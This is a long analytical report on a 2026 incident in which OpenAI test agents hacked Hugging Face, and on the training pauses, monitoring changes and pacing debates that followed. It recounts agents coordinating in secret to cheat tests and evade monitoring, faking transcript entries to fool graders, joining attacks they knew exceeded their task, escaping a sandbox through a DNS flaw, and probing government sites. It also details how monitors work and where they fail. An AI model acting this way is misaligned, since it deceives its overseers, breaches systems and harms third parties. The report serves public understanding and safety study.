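On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, which was logged at 14:43. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had treated the July 19 alert as one of the most severe and followed this rule,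 they would have paused the tests by about 12:33.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the talk of rogue machines distracts from a failure of basic engineering. She argues such talk lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful. The record supports much of her criticism, since many test environments shared one set of credentials and staff let a suspicious test continue. But the agents also exploited flaws nobody knew about, so better engineering might have slowed them without stopping them. Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, a fault in the models that better engineering would not fix.

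### What came out before the explanation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released four major models in the 49 days between the start of the intrusion on July 8 and the reports on August 26.

| Model | Release date | Days since July 8 | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 1 | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | 13 | OpenAI disclosed its role the same day |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 16 | OpenAI's preliminary account, without the date of the attack |
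| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 36 | Hugging Face's own 23-page analysis and a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference |

Three more models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, came out between the first warning signs in late May and July 8. Other companies' releases would add to the list. Segreto measured a gap of eight days between releases across seven companies in 2026. At that rate, about six models would come out in 49 days and 11 or 12 in 92.

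GPT-5.6 is the most important release on the list because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day before the alert that staff decided not to act on. It released the model to everyone four days after opening the July 5 incident. By then, agents in its tests were exchanging messages again and had internet access, but OpenAI did not find out for another ten days.

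Customers did not get the model in the form that attacked Hugging Face. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and surrounding software it provides for customers could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during ExploitGym. It also tested a second model, which reviews risky actions, on records from the incident and found that this reviewer would have flagged many of the actions. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and called some of them preliminary. They suggest that the release was less reckless than its timing makes it look, though OpenAI did not have these results on July 9.

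The L/I result is similar for OpenAI alone. GPT-6 Astra, the first main OpenAI model after the reports, came out on September 3, 100 days after the first sighting and 57 days after the intrusion began. At OpenAI's average interval of 58 days, L/I is about 1.7 counting from the first sighting and 1.0 counting from the intrusion. In fact, one main model, GPT-5.6, came out before OpenAI could apply the lesson, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra while it reviewed its safety practices.

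For this kind of failure, though, the time between releases may be the wrong interval to measure. The research model was never going to be released, and it did its damage during testing. The relevant interval was the time between large tests, which on July 5 was two days. OpenAI published an explanation of what it had restarted 50 days after the July 7 restart.

Other companies checked their own tests before they had the full explanation. After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic audited 141,006 of its test runs and found cases of its own, according to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Axios reported that Meta also found that its models had hacked real systems during testing. This is good evidence for disclosing a failure early, even when the company can't yet say much about it.

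### What the first explanation got wrong

OpenAI's July 21 account came quickly, but parts of it were later contradicted. The company wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. The agents mistakenly expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for cheating in this way, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

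Getting the motive right matters because hiding the answers is enough only if agents do nothing more than steal them. If agents also try to deceive whoever grades them, the company has to protect its own records as well. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed contained entries the agents had faked. All the fakes they noticed were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed better ones.

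It also took weeks to find out what had caused the agents' behavior. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that agents with hopeless tasks and a very large reasoning budget had kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. It is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

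On July 21 OpenAI mentioned a "pre-release model", and a week later it specified that this was a research prototype never intended for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem and later came to see it as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend. Security staff closed the hole in the network in two days in July, but finding out why a model looks for holes required searching millions of records from training and testing.

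### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behavior. They agreed on terms on July 29, eight days after the disclosure. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it valued at about $400,000.

| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
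|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, mostly from July 7 | The earlier incidents in training; the attack on OpenAI's own network after July 13 |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with the analysis | The research model that led the attack |
| Questions | What the agents did, why, and how they worked together | How training produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked |

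OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps in their data, and they revised their findings substantially each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the main message board during the week of the attack. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. A report based on the planned two days would have contained that mistake and probably others.

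The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what they could. This made the investigation much faster but left them less sure of the results, because they found errors in the model's analysis, expected that there were more, and could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, was misleading them about it.

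OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed 30 quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators wrote that, apart from the missing quotations and any redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR stands by its conclusions, but admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

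Critics thought the terms were too narrow. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and that dozens of fully independent people should have had as much time as they needed. METR itself has called for deeper access in future investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants to search training data for similar incidents and run experiments that remove parts of the data to see which ones cause the behavior.

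The narrow scope left out why staff who saw the agents' messages in May and June did not alert people higher up, which is the question most relevant to the next incident. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, and OpenAI wrote on August 26 that it was still reviewing that response. By then, 92 days after the first sighting, outsiders had a detailed account of the agents' actions during one week in July but knew very little about what people did in the six weeks before.

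### A case OpenAI did not disclose

These durations cover only incidents that became public. In late August, two outside researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorized AI agents found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a little-used German programming site. Agents had used the site as a message board for about two months, starting in May, to share ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitoring. Reuters reported this on September 4, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

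Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the company took to notice the wiki or understand what had happened there. Nolan noted that no US law requires the company to report such an incident. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report serious incidents to regulators, and two days for the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when.

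On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out voluntary rules for investigating and disclosing such behavior. OpenAI published six more cases with it, all from the previous six months.

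## GPT-6 Astra and the training pauses of August 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the company's first pause over safety. OpenAI then found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be skilled enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this possibility and released Astra 27 days later.

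| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause; its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports on the Hugging Face incident |
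| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

### The Critical rating

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

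OpenAI wrote in its August 7 announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), only that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. But it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It told the US government that it would delay the release, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

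OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that benchmark's tests were already public, and the model might have learned about them in training. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

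Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol had never built a complete browser attack in OpenAI's tests.

This is strong evidence of a large improvement, but the first condition requires "many" systems, and this covers only two. OpenAI seems to have resolved the remaining doubt by choosing the stricter rating, as a cautious developer would when applying a threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, because most of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical.

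### What OpenAI changed before it resumed

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that let them run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed.

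OpenAI now runs model-written code in stronger sandboxes. It cut riskier work off from the internet and arranged its network so that breaking into one service should not be enough to get out. It also removed shared services that agents could exploit, reduced programs' default permissions, and began using its own models to attack the defenses continuously. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, and on August 18 much of the work involving Astra was still paused because staff had not yet moved it.

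The new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity for every word fragment it produces. When one finds something suspicious, larger automated systems examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Under the new pause rule, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep running for about an hour after the first detection.

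OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computation as running it. If half of a training run's computation goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks and half to adjusting the model, monitoring adds 10% to the total, so a 50-day run takes 55 days on the same chips. Those five extra days are far fewer than the delay to the largest run, which lasted between 28 and 38 days if it began with the two-week pause in late July. Continuous monitoring can therefore take less time than stopping because a problem went unnoticed.

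Some of this monitoring depends on models writing down their real reasons. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company trained its models in a way meant to keep them from learning to hide their intentions in that writing. Three months after the release, the AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve fairly hard problems without written steps, which is a reason to rely less on this kind of monitoring. The detectors that monitor internal activity don't have this weakness, but the later stages examine only the problems those detectors recognize.

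### The evidence that Astra was safe enough

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking unauthorized actions. On tests of prompts designed to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop an attacker who kept trying, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. OpenAI therefore also used classifiers, applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky, and monitored those users across conversations.

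To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had escaped in July, and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

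OpenAI turned the incident into a test for its next main model in less than one release interval, which fits the learning cycle it describes. A result of zero attempted break-ins is stronger evidence the more trials were run. With 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about six attempts over the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. A model may also behave better because it recognizes the test, and the Hugging Face incident was very well known by September.

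OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had produced nearly all the published evidence itself, and it was still running a new round of red-teaming two days before launch. It left the details for the system card on launch day. To allow for mistakes, it gave access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak customers, and it warned everyone else that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. As with Claude Fable 5, a wide safety margin allowed an earlier release but inconvenienced users.

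### Whether the pause gave anyone more time

GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, exactly the average interval between OpenAI's main models since GPT-5. OpenAI could still have delayed it. A two-week delay would mean the planned interval was 42 days, and a four-week delay would mean it was 28, which OpenAI had done twice before. The pause may have turned an unusually short interval into an ordinary one. Either way, customers, defenders and lawmakers got no more time than usual.

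OpenAI's testers had 27 days, or 19 working days, between the first warning and the release, close to the 20 business days in the European code. Outsiders learned that Astra was definitely Critical two days before they could use it. They had eight days to read the Hugging Face reports, which was too little time for independent researchers to design tests based on them and for OpenAI to act on the results.

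Most of the training pause could not have affected the September release anyway. OpenAI wrote that the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so the run it restarted on August 28 did not have to finish before Astra came out. OpenAI also kept working on customer products throughout. Pausing training and delaying a release therefore help against different dangers:

- Delaying a release keeps a finished model from people who would misuse it and gives defenders time to prepare. The developer's own staff can go on using the model, so a delay does little against a model that causes harm during training or testing, as happened at Hugging Face.
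- Pausing training reduces the danger inside the company and gives engineers time to repair their systems. The public may notice nothing for months, because the company can still sell what it has already trained.

The paused runs could have delayed the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, well above the average interval, and OpenAI paused training again during that time. But GPT-5.6 came out 77 days after GPT-5.5 without either of these pauses, so the longer interval is weak evidence that the pauses caused a delay.

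Pressure from staff may also have influenced the decision to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Several of its safety leaders had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the short testing of o3 in 2025.

### Anthropic's pauses

On August 14, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On August 31 it disclosed that it had in fact paused some work after incidents in which its own models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* listed what had stopped:

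| Work on unreleased models | Length of pause |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests run by outsiders | Not stated |
| Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests | Brief |
| Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 |

An environment here is a set of tasks and tools in which a model practices. During the pauses, Anthropic added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. It kept the remaining environments closed until someone had reviewed them by hand or updated their monitoring. If "several weeks" means at least three, some training was probably still paused on August 14. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic had denied the need for a general pause on its best models and had stopped only certain kinds of training. But outsiders could not have known about the pauses at the time.

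Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the move began in April, so it was not originally a response to the July incidents. Pre-training researchers also took on security tasks, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job. This rule is better than a fixed date because it ties the end of the effort to a result. However, the criteria governed when staff could return to their jobs, and the public had no comparable list of conditions for restarting training.

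Anthropic released no main model between Opus 5 on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, the day after the disclosure. That 39-day gap was longer than its usual interval in 2026 but shorter than the later 42-day gap before Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 followed Fable 5.1 after three weeks, and Sonnet 5.5 came out six days after that. Here too, the release dates don't show how much time Anthropic lost to the pause.

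Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed both companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

### The pauses that followed

On September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, an agent in training found a gap in the company's new defenses. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it used a fault in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for restarting, which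 were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out more red-teaming.

OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing on September 25 that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that agents had found developers' access keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

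Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on October 24, so the pause in training OpenAI's strongest models lasted about four weeks at most. The company released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, days into the pause, which shows how little a training pause can affect releases in the short run.

The September failure also shows how a company can learn from a wrong assumption. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did, so when the agent got out, OpenAI could say which assumption had failed. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce safety cases before continuing any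 frontier reinforcement-learning run, but admitted that these could not yet be as rigorous as in aviation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted more time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the announcement, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the passage about the delay.

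A single six-week delay lengthens only one release interval. If a company normally releases a model every 66 days, as Anthropic recently has with its largest ones, that interval becomes 108 days. In the invented example in which a lesson takes 120 days to reach a new model, L/I falls from 1.8 to 1.1 for one release and then returns to 1.8. The company could also hide the delay by releasing improved versions of its existing models in the meantime.

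Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. This smaller measure may have a more lasting effect because it applies to every new model. It slows the use of AI to build AI, though it need not delay public releases.

### The case for slowing together

During the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather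 than a fixed delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

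This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, except that Amodei concludes the learning needs more time. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and had begun working with such evaluators by November. The evaluators could give companies a way to tell whether their rivals are waiting, which companies lacked in the earlier payoff example.

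In that example, no company would wait alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did. The incidents may have changed the payoffs. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so another loss of control could have hurt them far more than losing customers for a few weeks. They also mostly paused training, which customers don't see, so they gave up little immediate revenue. A longer delay would hurt them more. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

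President Trump used the same lead as an argument against slowing down. After meeting China's president in September, he agreed to share information about AI dangers but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, agreed with Amodei that the United States had room to take reasonable precautions, but criticized even Anthropic's safety standards as badly inadequate. If he is right, a company that sets an example for others while racing to stay ahead may speed up the race more than it improves safety.

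### The antitrust dispute

A company can postpone a model on its own, but an agreement among competitors to postpone theirs together may be an illegal restriction on what they sell under US antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an agreement to slow it, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

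Altman's position fits most of what the two companies did between July and November. Each paused its training, repaired its systems and published its findings without needing a rival's consent. Amodei's position fits a step they had not taken, which was to agree on a shared limit on the pace of development. Each company would need to know that the others had accepted the limit, and the talks needed to reach it are the kind most likely to draw a lawsuit.

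Legislation could avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. In November Amodei proposed that a federal law include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules for pacing frontier development. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the federal one. Mowshowitz supported both conditions.

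## How fast companies, users and lawmakers adapt

Four companies released new models in the first three days of September 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that gradual releases would give people and institutions time to adapt. By 2026 many software developers were switching to new models within weeks, but larger companies needed longer to change how they worked. New York's frontier AI law, which the legislature passed when OpenAI's strongest model was o3, had still not taken effect in September.

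### Model fatigue

Altman told CNBC that week that all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from summer vacation, 凤凰网科技 reported. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, did not think the timing was a coincidence. He said developers were competing for customers' budgets and wanted to show they were innovating at least as fast as their rivals.

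Customers had to compare all these products. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI startup Runpod, said "model fatigue" had become a real problem, although he was excited about the progress. Suresh Vasudevan, the chief executive of Clockwork Systems, said his company might want to compare ten models for a task but test only five, because testing uses scarce computing power. Noah Faro, the technical lead at the finance startup Farsight, said most of that week's releases were point releases. In his view, only two recent models had really changed the industry: Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. A buyer could keep up with two important models in two months, but can't know which two they are without testing the others.

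Judging a model also takes time. When GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out on the same day in July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* called release day the worst day to evaluate a new model. In September, three more models came out within two days of Fable 5.1.

Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI’s rapid progress* that new models were already causing confusion in September 2024. By Segreto's count, companies were then releasing flagships at less than a third of the 2026 rate. Complaints about the pace alone therefore don't show how much harder it has become to keep up.

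Business leaders told Axios in the spring of 2026 that their IT departments were turning down long-term contracts for particular models so that they could change providers (*AI's endless game of thrones*). That protects their budgets, but a company that expects to change models again soon has less reason to redesign its work around the current one.

### How quickly customers switch

Switching to a newer model means giving it the same work, while adapting means changing the work itself, training people to do it differently, and revising the controls on what the model may do.

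The fastest switching appears in data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway gives developers access to many companies' models through one service and handles more than 100 trillion tokens a month. CDR.cz's *Ještě nedávno to byla špička, dnes už ji vývojáři opouštějí* reported Vercel's figures for October 2026. A typical model reached its highest use within its first month, and four weeks after that peak, three quarters of the teams had stopped using it. Vercel estimated a model's half-life at about six weeks, which is consistent with the other figures if it counts from the release. If teams leave at a steady rate and three quarters are gone after four weeks, half are gone two weeks after the peak, or about six weeks after release.

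More than half of October's requests went to models that had been on the gateway for less than 60 days, a share that had never exceeded 30% before September. Among teams that used at least 10 million tokens a month, about half changed their most-used model in October, and 60% of those moved to a different developer.

Customers may not have become that much quicker in two months, because a price war had also given them more and cheaper models to choose from, as Nolan reported in *What AI slowdown?* (2026). Opus 5.5 took about a seventh of all spending on the gateway in its first full month. Some customers had already moved quickly in June, when Fable 5 received 22% as many requests as Opus 4.8 within four days of its release, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on the fourth day because of the government order, so those customers had to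 move back.

Vercel's customers are unusually well prepared to switch models. In the first edition of its index, Vercel reported that heavy users spread their work across more than 30 models on average. Even so, seven in ten of the teams it tracked in October used a model at least ten months old, though usually for a tiny part of their work.

Other groups of customers move much more slowly. In March 2026, the most common model among companies that use Datadog to monitor their AI applications was still GPT-4o, according to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026). GPT-4o was 22 months old, and OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, 84% of tokens in the summer of 2026 went to models below the state of the art, according to Tunguz. The six most popular of these offered about 77% of the best models' performance at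 2.5% of Fable 5's price. Many customers therefore want a cheaper model that is good enough, and they can ignore a new flagship until cheaper models match its abilities.

The cost of switching depends on what already relies on the old model. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported that 47% of them said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of these:

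- 70% said it took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model, and 36% said it took more than a month.
- 13% said it took almost no effort.
- 45% said that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

Engineers write prompts, tools and tests for a particular model, and a new one may respond to them differently. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Box now tests models together with the software around them. PayPal used to train models further on its own examples but cut back, partly because it had to repeat that training for every new model.

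OpenAI's main models have recently come out 58 days apart on average. A company that adopted every one and took five weeks to make each switch would spend 60% of its time switching. Skipping every other model would halve that. Most larger companies seem to skip many more, since fewer than half of those in the survey had replaced a model even once in a year when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more than 30.

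### How long it takes to change work and rules

Jobs change more slowly than the software people use in them. McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025) surveyed managers and staff in about 100 countries in July 2024, some 20 months after ChatGPT came out. Among respondents whose organizations used generative AI, 21% said the organization had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with payroll records. It found that two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users were saving about 3% of their working time on average, with no measurable effect on pay or hours. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks, so organizations may now have more reason to reorganize.

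OpenAI shows how fast an organization can move when its staff know the technology well. *The work now within reach* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's researchers handing agents infrastructure problems that had once required specialists. But OpenAI changed its work faster than its controls, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed. Other companies can now give agents similar access without a security team like OpenAI's, and Abbasi said he was as worried by how easily companies deploy agents as by what the agents could do. Writing about the same week in September, the IT advisers Tauschek and Wong said in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) that capability was rising faster than companies could change how they operate.

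American schools also adopted AI faster than they set rules for it. In RAND's *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), just over half of students and of teachers in the main subjects said they used AI for school. Only 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on it, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Professions can also be slow to adapt. The American Bar Association published its first formal ethics opinion on lawyers' use of generative AI 607 days after ChatGPT came out, on July 29, 2024. More than a year earlier, a New York judge had fined lawyers who submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented.

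These rules don't have to change with every model. The bar association told lawyers to check AI output, protect clients' secrets and understand the tools they use, and that advice still applied after GPT-5 and GPT-6. A rule needs rewriting when a new ability undermines it, for instance when a school relies on take-home essays that a model can now write. The time between large jumps in ability therefore matters more to schools and professions than the time between releases. But small releases can add up to a large jump without any one of them prompting a school to review its rules.

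### Whether slow adoption protects society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argue that slow adoption is normal and mostly helpful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the adoption and spread of those products through society. A better model changes only the beginning of this sequence. Hospitals, banks and factories still have to work out where they can trust it and reorganize before they get much benefit. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's main economic effects to take decades too, which would give society time to notice and respond to mistakes.

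They also expect organizations to be most careful where errors do the most harm. One example is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the signs it used was that a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Experiences like this make hospitals test the next tool more slowly, which limits how many patients a bad model can hurt.

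Vercel's data are consistent with this argument, because a team that changes the model behind an application has not reorganized anything. But quick switching can weaken the protection. If a company wrote its agent's permissions for last year's model, a replacement may be able to do much more damage with them. Narayanan and Kapoor count on organizations to add capability and oversight together, whereas replacing a model adds only capability.

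Slow adoption also protects less well against harms that a few people can cause. Suppose a billion people use AI and only one in 1,000 learns to use a new ability in the first month. The average person's life would barely change, but a million people would have the ability. If one in 10,000 of them wanted to break into computer networks, there would be 100 new attackers. Attackers also don't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any wider adoption of the research model.

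Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers face obstacles too and that defenders can use the same tools. They would rely mostly on ordinary defenses outside the model, such as email filters and software repair, which work whatever model the attacker uses. Project Glasswing supports their point that defenders can use the same tools, but fixes protect no one until they are installed, so in cybersecurity slow diffusion hurts defenders more than attackers.

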